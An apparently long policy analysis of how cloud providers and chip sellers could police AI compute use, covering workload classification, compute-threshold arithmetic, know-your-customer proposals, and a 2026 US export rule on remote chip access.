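Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers take on four roles. As *securers*, they protect models and data from theft. As *record keepers*, they store information about who used how much compute. As *verifiers*, they check who a customer is and whether its use of the chips matches what it told them. As *enforcers*, they limit or end access for customers who break the rules.

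Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run. A cloud provider could refuse to supply enough chips for such a run until the developer proved it had given notice. It could also check a customer's claim to be training several small models, and report a mismatch.

Providers already do much of the record keeping, because they need the same data for billing. They also routinely close accounts. But they usually can't block a particular model, because they would have to read a customer's code to know which model the customer was running. If a regulator banned a dangerous model, a provider could close the account of a known user but might not find anyone else who had a copy.

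A cloud provider's security is good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues consider it almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. The provider also can't protect a developer whose staff are careless with passwords.

### What the hardware reveals

Verification is the hardest of the four roles because providers promise not to look at customers' code and data. They have to rely on other information, which the table summarises from Heim and colleagues' survey.

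| Information | What it helps to establish | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Who the customer is | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Which chips are working together, and on what kind of job | Generally | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
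| Activity inside each server's chips | Operations performed, and the kind of job | Some do | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Code and data | Which model is running and what it learns from | No | The provider can't normally inspect it |

*Workload classification* means using such data to work out what kind of job a customer is running. A large pre-training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate for weeks. Its servers exchange data with each other in regular patterns but communicate little with the outside internet. A chatbot service constantly exchanges text with its users, and its activity rises and falls with demand.

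Researchers tested classification software on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT. It was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs a job used. Heim and colleagues warn that classifying jobs in commercial data centres would be harder, because the researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough if few jobs are reportable. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs, including 10 training runs it had to report, and its software classified 95% of each kind correctly, the software would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six reports would be wrong.

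Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers also ask customers what they are doing and investigate only when the answer doesn't fit the data. A customer could alter a job's pattern to mislead the provider, but the lost efficiency would be expensive on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. Ordinary changes in how developers train models may be a bigger problem than deliberate deception. Developers now have models generate large amounts of text during post-training, so some training probably looks more like inference than it did when the paper was written in 2024.

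### Can a provider tell whether a customer crossed 10^26?

*Compute accounting* means estimating how many operations a customer performed. Suppose a developer rents 30,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could perform

30,000 × (989 × 10^12) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 operations

If the provider assumes a utilisation of 30% to 50%, the total falls to between 6.9 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26. But the developer may not have spent all of it on one model. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use can be two to four times the compute used in training itself, because of repeated refinements. If only a quarter went into the final run, the lower bound drops to 1.7 × 10^25.

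The next table applies the same assumptions to other customers who rent for 90 days.

| H100s rented | Lowest estimate (30% utilisation, a quarter on one run) | Highest estimate (50% utilisation, all on one run) | Did a run cross 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 30,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Unclear |
| 100,000 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Unclear |
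| 200,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^26 | Yes |

The bill alone isn't enough to tell whether a customer with between about 26,000 and 173,000 chips crossed the compute threshold. If the developer might have used 8-bit numbers, the highest estimates double and the uncertain range begins at about 13,000 chips. The bill is still a useful filter, since it is enough to rule out the customer with 10,000 chips without further inquiry.

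Better measurements would resolve some of the unclear cases. Counters on the chips that record their activity might show that the 30,000 chips ran at 40% utilisation. The developer would then have performed a total of 9.2 × 10^25 operations, so no single run on those chips could have crossed the threshold. At the same utilisation, 100,000 chips would have performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and the provider would also need to know how the developer divided the chips between jobs. Traffic between servers might reveal four separate runs of 7.7 × 10^25 operations, all below the threshold. Some customers install all the software on their servers themselves. The provider may then be unable to read the counters, but it can still measure power and network traffic.

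### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require KYC checks only for customers above a compute threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount of compute used to train leading models such as GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would have affected very few customers.

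The provider would collect a corporate customer's proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, and the identity of every *beneficial owner*, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would also ask what the customer wanted the compute for and watch for use that didn't match the answer. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs of high risk include being on a US blacklist, an unclear source of money, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

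A provider may not know at the start how much compute a customer will use. Egan and Heim therefore recommend issuing warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off access at the threshold if the checks are incomplete. With a threshold of 10^26, the customer with 30,000 chips at 40% utilisation would trigger the warnings after about 49 and 78 days and reach the threshold after 98. Egan and Heim expect few customers to fall near the threshold, because most use either far less compute or far more. Customers who want thousands of chips also usually have to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider learns of their plans early.

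Providers might ignore these duties if nobody enforced them. US banks largely ignored the cash-reporting rule until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose substantial fines for deliberate violations, and suggest financial rewards for employees who report them. Banks later filed many unnecessary reports, which suggests that such fines should not punish only missed cases.

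### The US proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a much broader scheme. US companies that rent out servers and storage would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little compute those customers used. Each company could have adapted its checks to its size and risks, and applied for an exemption if it followed approved practices against abuse.

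These companies would also have had to report some AI training by foreign customers. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, this duty would have applied when a company knew of a transaction that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The proposal defined knowledge as broadly as the export rules do, so a company could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not looking.

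Commerce's proposal would have given a provider 15 days to report who the customer was, how much compute the training run used, when it would start and end, and how the customer protected the model. But it set no compute threshold for a "large" model. Welch and Fist (2024) point out in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that its only technical figure was "at least tens of billions of parameters", which is vague and doesn't indicate how long the training took. Commerce planned to set more detailed technical conditions separately. Without them, a provider could not have used its chip-hour records to decide which runs to report.

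The proposal also covered foreign resellers, which rent capacity from a US provider and rent it out again. The US provider sees a reseller's total use but not necessarily the reseller's customers. The provider would have had to make resellers verify their customers and report large training runs, and to cut off resellers that failed to report. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* stresses that the US provider would be responsible for its resellers' compliance. Violations would have carried significant civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

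Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict a foreign customer, or a whole country, after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity. According to Welch and Fist, providers would have had 180 days to comply, twice as long as the 90-day rental in the example above. Heim and colleagues add that this power did not cover a customer training a model that might become dangerous later.

Industry objections began in 2021, when Commerce first asked for views on identifying foreign customers. Companies said that compliance would be expensive, that skilled attackers would get past identity checks, and that foreign customers might move to non-American providers. Some also worried about conflicts with European data-protection law. Many companies with an interest in the 2024 proposal were much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. i2Coalition, a trade group for cloud, data-centre and web-hosting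 companies, describes most of its members as small or medium-sized in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Georgetown University researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks despite their limitations. But they advised BIS not to start monitoring AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules. If the United States acted alone, customers could avoid being reported by renting from a provider in another country.

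The proposal does not appear to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which called for the training reports, but had left in place his own January 2021 order, which called for the identity checks. The KYC duties now in force come from export-control rules instead.

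### Work that a provider can't see

A developer could divide a training run between several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult if the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models. The next generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold, and few companies have enough chips. This argument works for a run of 10^27 operations when the threshold is 10^26, but it is much weaker for a run of 1.5 × 10^26, which two providers could share.

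Providers could make this harder by recording a customer's computing speed as well as its total use. A customer with a cluster fast enough to reach the threshold in a normal run would then attract attention even if it left early. Providers could also compare customer lists, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. They suggest *private set intersection*, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. This would miss a customer who used a different shell company with each provider. Welch and Fist observe that anyone who can pay for a leading training run can also afford shell companies and false documents.

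A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report it. For such developers, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator. Egan and Heim think including these developers in a US scheme would probably require new legal authority.

*Confidential computing* creates a different blind spot by running a customer's code in a protected part of the chip that the provider can't read. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, but it can't inspect the work, even with good reason. The same technology could eventually help a regulator, because the chip can certify a fact about a job without revealing the rest. For example, a developer might prove that it had run a required safety test. In 2024, Heim and colleagues reported that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

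### When the provider has a stake in the customer

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer who rents 30,000 chips for 90 days pays about $130 million, so the provider, like a chip seller, has a strong reason not to turn such a customer away.

The conflict is worse if the provider has also invested in the developer, because it then profits when the developer advances quickly. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases. When they wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

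A cloud company may also compete with its customer. Welch and Fist ask whether a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud provider to track the models it was developing, when such providers often sell competing models. A provider that backs one developer and competes with another has a reason to watch the competitor more closely. These concerns are based on the companies' incentives and are not evidence that any provider has filed a false report.

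Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, licences for compute providers and rules that keep them sufficiently independent of their customers. They also support a registry of advanced chip sales. A registry would let regulators count a provider's chips without relying on the provider's reports, but it wouldn't show how anyone used them.

### Privacy and commercial secrets

Customers have reason to worry even if a provider never reads their code. A competitor who learned the size and dates of a training run could infer when to expect a new model and how ambitious it is. KYC checks also collect personal data, and Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the home addresses and birth dates of a company's owners.

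Governments could misuse the information too. Heim and colleagues point out that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. They also cite a 2022 US surveillance order that required Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

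Defenders of cloud oversight reply that it can rely on data providers already hold for billing. They would limit it to the few companies that train the largest models, and European privacy law protects individuals much more strongly than companies. These points reasonably defend Egan and Heim's scheme, but not the January 2024 identity checks, which covered every foreign customer.

Heim and colleagues would also have providers keep most records themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would receive less information, but a provider that may have invested in the customer would have more discretion. For customers in allied countries, they suggest that the provider report to the customer's own government, which could share some information with Washington. This might ease European objections, but each allied government would first have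 to agree to take part.

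## How does the US rule of November 2026 make chip sellers and data centres police remote access?

The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers apparently never became law, but the November 2026 rule requires similar checks as a condition of selling chips to data centres abroad. It is meant to close a gap in the export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but apparently let them rent the same chips in other countries.

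### How Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy

Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export an advanced chip if it is "for an entity" based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or for one whose ultimate parent is based there. This headquarters test stops a Chinese company from buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The test did not clearly cover renting. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 H100s, installs them near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to a developer in Beijing. The buyer is Malaysian, and the chips stay in Malaysia. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had also said in a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reasoned that the provider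 ships nothing to the user.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China. But Chinese companies had less need for smuggled chips if they could lawfully rent chips in those countries.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have covered exports to these countries under a worldwide licensing system. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year per buyer. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models.

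After BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, the Trump administration still imposed many of the same customer checks in individual deals (Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026).

The decision also led exporters to ask whether the headquarters test had lapsed, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that test into its new worldwide licence requirement for the more powerful class of chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirms that it had not. The guidance doesn't mention renting, and it let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

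The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services, but it has not become law.

### What section 744.24 covers

BIS issued the rule without waiting for Congress, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale take this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) for AI because a recent executive order requires it.

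The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence when an exporter knows that controlled goods are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to covered companies. A *covered company* is one based in Macau or in any of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, or one whose ultimate parent is based there. The 22 include China, Russia and Iran. BIS considers applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

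The section covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Exporters can often ignore a small share of American content in a foreign-made product, but Holland & Knight warn that they can't under this section if they have reason to know of the restricted use. The published performance limits determine which chips count as advanced, so the section appears to leave out Nvidia's H20. If so, a data centre could rent Chinese companies any number of H20s.

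The section covers compute provided "to or for" a covered company, so it also applies to indirect access. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the data centre must count those chips. BIS's explanation of the rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, also mentions customers who provide models to a covered company. Read literally, that could include a start-up that trains a model for its own purposes and later sells a Chinese company access to it.

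BIS adds up the compute at *linked data centers*, which are separate sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. Suppose an operator provides Chinese customers with 200 H100s at each of four sites. If the sites are linked, the total is 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold. If the operator runs them as four unconnected businesses, each site is well below the threshold.

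A data centre can also come under the section after it has received its chips. If it starts providing covered companies with more than the threshold amount, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that requires a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale.

The section exempts *commercial recommender systems*, which rank or suggest products and content, as on a shopping site or video app. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. The data centre must provide the compute only for such systems, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify, so a video app could use the exempt chips to choose clips but not to make them. The data centre may be unable to verify that a customer's system only recommends content without inspecting the customer's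 code.

Data centres that provided "significant" compute to covered companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

### How much compute is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H100s at the threshold is

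12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide covered companies with up to 757 H100s without a licence under section 744.24. The table gives the equivalent limits for other hardware, based on the National Law Review's estimates of TPP.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 573 |
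| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 222 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 4 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 3 |

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s calculating with 16-bit numbers perform

758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

These chips would take about 33 million seconds, or nearly 13 months, to perform 10^25 operations. Other chips with the same combined TPP would take about as long, and using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time. The next table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take at the same speed.

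| Training run | FLOP | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for general-purpose models | 10^23 | 4 days |
| Estimated pre-training of DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 13 months |
| Threshold in US state laws | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

The threshold is therefore low enough to catch any covered company that rents enough chips from one operator to train a leading model in a reasonable time. For example, the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 had an aggregate TPP 2.7 times the threshold. But a company could train a fairly strong model without exceeding the threshold by running fewer chips for longer, because the threshold limits computing speed rather than the total number of operations.

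The section also covers much smaller customers than earlier proposals did. Executive Order 14110 required reports on computing clusters about 130 times as fast as 758 H100s. Renting that many H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs about $36,000 a day, or $13 million a year, which many large companies could afford. The chips would use roughly one megawatt before cooling, while BIS's May 2025 guidance drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts.

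WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, which was more than twice as high. But the two figures measure different things. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the chips one buyer could import in a year, whoever used them. The new threshold applies only to the share of a data centre's capacity that covered companies use, so an operator without such customers can have any number of chips.

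A low threshold makes more sense if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to restrict inference as well as training. BIS describes its target as computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. Running a model for military intelligence, for example, may take far fewer chips than training it. But the same chips could run an ordinary customer-service chatbot, and their TPP would be the same for either use.

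It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. WilmerHale reads the rule as counting the access that covered companies receive, which suggests a combined total. Ten unrelated Chinese firms with 80 H100s each would then exceed the threshold, although none could train a large model in a reasonable time. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as the amount provided to "a" company, which would put each of the ten firms far below it.

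Operators have a reason to stay just under the threshold. One that rents 800 H100s to Chinese customers could avoid the new licence requirement by cutting the number to 757. At $2 per chip-hour, it would lose about $750,000 of its $14 million in annual revenue from those rentals. If many operators do the same, rentals to covered companies should bunch at 757 H100s, or at three or four racks of newer chips. This would do little harm to the rule's purpose, because the customers would have less compute. Splitting a customer's work between unconnected operators would do more harm, since the total could be far above the threshold while each operator stayed below it.

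### Why the seller has to know its customer's customers

A chip seller can't see who uses a data centre over the network, so the rule makes it depend on the operator's records. To show that it did not know about a restricted use, the seller must obtain information about the operator's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone based in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer.

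If the operator won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew of a restricted use. The seller can go ahead if it resolves the doubt first, for example by obtaining the missing records from the customers. It must also warn a recipient that any later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission, according to the National Law Review.

Suppose Dell sells servers to a data-centre operator in Germany and asks the operator who rents its capacity. The operator says its largest customer is a software company in Dubai. Dell must find out whether the operator checked who owns that company. If the company's ultimate parent is a Chinese group and the company will use more than the threshold amount, Dell needs a licence. If the operator refuses to discuss its customers, Dell can't use the refusal to claim ignorance.

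Under the presumption, sellers gain less from asking few questions. In the earlier example of a $100 million chip order, increasing the chance of proving knowledge from 20% to 80% would raise the expected fine from $3 million to $12 million. The seller would still profit on average, so BIS also needs to discover a larger share of violations.

Chip rental should be easier to investigate than chip smuggling, because the chips stay in place and the operator keeps billing records. But the operator is in another country, where BIS has few agents. An operator who wants to hide a customer can also supply false records, like the forged leases alleged in the Supermicro case. Such records would not trigger the presumption, although other warning signs might still count as knowledge.

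BIS says the ownership checks will stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight think the checks may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. That could help with cases like Megaspeed's loan from an Alibaba subsidiary, but it also leaves sellers unsure how much influence makes someone a parent. A Chinese fund with a 10% stake in a Singaporean developer would appear in the checks, but it would not ordinarily be the developer's ultimate parent.

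An operator that plans to buy more American chips has a strong reason to cooperate, because a refusal could stop its next delivery. BIS would have to rely on the threat of future restrictions, which is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it needs and earns most of its income from Chinese customers.

### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between approved parties, but BIS's summary mentions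 only the five countries.

Under the five-country requirement, no licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports detailing the products. An American cloud company in Malaysia must still obey section 744.24, because the exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. The table shows how the two requirements would apply to a new delivery of H100s, assuming no other control applies.

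| Data centre | Chips rented to covered companies | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | None | No |
| German company in Germany | 800 H100s | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | None | Yes, because of the country |
| US company in Malaysia | None | No, but the supplier must report monthly |
| US company in Malaysia | 800 H100s | Yes, under section 744.24 |
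| US company in Virginia | 800 H100s | No, because nobody exports the chips |

A country test is easier for sellers to apply than section 744.24, because they don't need to know who rents the chips. It also lets BIS examine a large order before the chips leave, and that review might have exposed a buyer with nowhere to install them. But it burdens every Malaysian operator, including those with no Chinese customers, and gives their American competitors an advantage. Smugglers can also move to a country that isn't on the list.

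BIS has warned that it may penalise governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or tightening export controls on them. Malaysia has already acted on a related measure. On 24 November it advised data-centre operators not to host or serve Megaspeed and the six other companies Washington had just blacklisted, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports.

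### Was renting already illegal?

The most contested part of the rule concerns past sales. BIS now claims that its 2023 headquarters test "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where a covered company receives the chips or is their declared user. It says the words "for an entity" also apply when such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the centre's total compute. BIS advises exporters who broke this requirement to report themselves.

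BIS has a reasonable argument in some cases. If a seller shipped 5,000 chips to a Malaysian data centre built for a single Chinese tenant, the seller arguably exported them "for" that tenant. The 2009 opinion covered whether a cloud service is an export, but not whether the earlier sale of the hardware needed a licence.

But BIS's conduct suggests that it saw renting as a gap in the rules. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Its summary of the November rule describes "new restrictions" on data centres that supply compute remotely. Supporters in Congress understood the rule the same way. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, said the rule would close "loopholes" that China had exploited for years, and a loophole is normally something the law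 allows.

Lawyers have mostly been sceptical of BIS's claims about past deployments. Morrison Foerster call them "contestable", and the National Law Review describes them as retroactive. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the existing rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access. These firms advise companies that could face penalties under BIS's claims, so they have some reason to emphasise the weaknesses. Still, the wording Holland & Knight quote from the 2023 control contains no percentage, and a company reading it in 2024 could hardly have known that the limit was 50%.

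The 50% test still matters for new sales because it can apply below the new 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Suppose a small data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company. Those 600 chips total only 9.5 million TPP but make up 60% of the data centre, so on BIS's reading the chips needed a licence under the 2023 control. If the same company rented 4,000 H100s at a centre with 10,000, it would not meet the 50% test but would far exceed the new threshold. An operator therefore has to check both how much TPP a customer rents and what share of the data centre that is.

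BIS's position also forces companies to decide whether to report sales they thought were lawful. Reporting a sale means admitting to a violation that a court might not recognise, but staying silent risks a larger penalty if BIS's reading prevails. Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia suggest that billions of dollars could be at stake, although nobody has established how many of those exports would meet the 50% test.

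### Can BIS regulate a service?

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods, software and technology, but renting out a computer is a service. BIS can reply that it is still regulating the hardware, by restricting what someone may do with a chip after export. That argument is stronger when an exporter ships new chips to a data centre whose plans it knows than when an operator that lawfully imported its chips years ago signs up another customer.

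The 90-day transition raises the same problem. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which legal prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift. The rule also doesn't define the "significant" amount of compute that makes a licence necessary, though BIS probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the transition. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, but must comply in the meantime.

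### Large clouds and American data centres

Large cloud companies are more likely to exceed the threshold than small ones, because they usually run their sites as one network. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) warns that spreading work across a distributed cloud does not avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they provide to covered companies from the rest. This would make the count easier, but the operator would lose some of the efficiency of sharing chips between customers.

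The aggregation rule is still hard to do without, because if BIS counted each building separately, an operator could split a 3,000-chip cluster across four nearby buildings and connect them with fast cables. But it is hard to decide when two sites are linked. Almost all cloud sites exchange some data, and a backup copy in another country doesn't help anyone train a model. A narrower definition might count only sites that can work on the same job.

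Section 744.24 doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States. The National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new section, although other restrictions might apply. No federal rule appears to require American providers to make the customer checks that BIS now expects from foreign ones. One argument for treating American sites differently is that US authorities can more easily demand their records and cut off a customer. But the gap could draw Chinese customers from Malaysian data centres to American ones, which would bring them under closer US jurisdiction without reducing their computing power.

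### Costs for operators

Operators must trace the ownership of their customers and sometimes of their customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not entitle operators to ask for this information. An operator that can't get a licence by February may have to interrupt a service it has promised, and could face a claim for breach of contract. Katten add that the rule affects lenders too, since a data centre that loses its main tenant may be unable to repay its loans.

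The rule burdens even data centres that have no connection to China. A German operator with only European customers must still satisfy its supplier that none of them is under Chinese control. It may have to give an American hardware company ownership details that its customers regard as confidential. The supplier has little reason to accept a brief answer, because it is presumed to have knowledge if the answer proves inadequate. Banks responded to a similar risk by filing unnecessary reports. Chip sellers could respond by demanding far more information than the rule requires, or by refusing small operators whose orders don't justify the effort.

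## Which changes would make these rules harder to evade, and how long could they last?

Legislators can make a compute threshold harder to evade by updating it, adding a test of the model's abilities, or attaching the duties to the developer instead of the model. Each change closes a known gap, but it also gives developers something new to adjust to avoid the rules.

### Updating the threshold

Scheduled updates lower a compute threshold as developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Suppose a law set its threshold at 10^25 operations in January 2027 and cut it to a third every January, assuming the compute needed falls at the same rate. By January 2030 the threshold would be about 3.7 × 10^23. If the compute needed actually fell sixfold a year, a developer could reach the original capability with 4.6 × 10^22 operations, an eighth of the threshold. A yearly review could use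 the latest estimates, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research warning that procedural hurdles slow such reviews. With each cut, a regulator that may have only a few dozen staff would also have to oversee more models.

Developers could also avoid a lower threshold by starting to train before it takes effect. The first cut would lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10^24 operations in January 2028. If the law applied the threshold in force when training began, a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^24 operations for February 2028 could start in December 2027 instead. Applying each new threshold to every model still in use would remove this incentive, but it would impose new duties on developers who had complied when they trained their models.

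The threshold could instead be a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, say a tenth, so that it would update automatically. But one company could then raise it for everyone by training a larger model. A run of 10^27 operations would raise the threshold to 10^26, though models trained with just under 10^26 operations would be no safer than before.

### Adding a capability test

A capability test addresses the more serious problem of strong models that fall below the compute threshold. A law is harder to evade if duties apply to models that exceed either the compute threshold or a set capability score, rather than only to models that exceed both, because a developer then has to stay below both to escape. The EU can already designate a capable model below 10^25 FLOP, but only if somebody notices the model.

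A law could make that depend less on luck by requiring a short standard test for any model trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations. This would cover DeepSeek-R1-0528, which took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. It would also mean more testing, including of many harmless models. Ansari finds that even writers who favour compute thresholds also want capability tests and post-release monitoring.

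A developer that runs its own tests can game them. Suppose full duties begin at a score of 50%, and a model solves 10% of problems at the first attempt. The developer could report 10%, then sell the model with software that makes 20 attempts at each problem and solves 88%. The rule would therefore have to specify how much inference compute the test allows, and the regulator would have to run some tests itself.

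### Duties that follow the developer

A compute count for a single model leaves out most of a developer's work. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for attaching duties to the companies that develop the most advanced AI, for example based on their research and development spending. That spending includes the experiments that produce efficient training methods. These duties could also cover models that a company uses only internally, which the AI Act may not reach.

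Companies can adjust their spending figures too. Suppose the duties began at $1 billion of AI research spending a year. A company that spends $1.2 billion could move $400 million of it to a separate laboratory, which would leave both below the threshold. California counts affiliates' revenue in its revenue test, and a similar provision for spending would prevent this if the laboratory were an affiliate. But an outside contractor might not count as one. Accountants also have some freedom to decide what counts as research. If $250 million of the $1.2 billion paid for engineers who both improve models and maintain products, the company could call all their work maintenance and report $950 million.

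A spending test would miss a small company that builds a strong model cheaply, for instance by distillation, and the compute threshold may miss it too. The spending test is therefore more useful alongside a compute threshold and a capability test than as a replacement for them.

### Registries, import disclosure and audits

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identifier at the factory and record its later sales and movements. This would help because sellers lose track of chips after delivery. In the Megaspeed case, investigators would have known which of the roughly 50,000 unaccounted-for chips to ask about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry as achievable in the near term. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made logic chips below 14 nanometres, so officials could record new chips at a few places. Registering chips that companies have already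 sold would be much harder.

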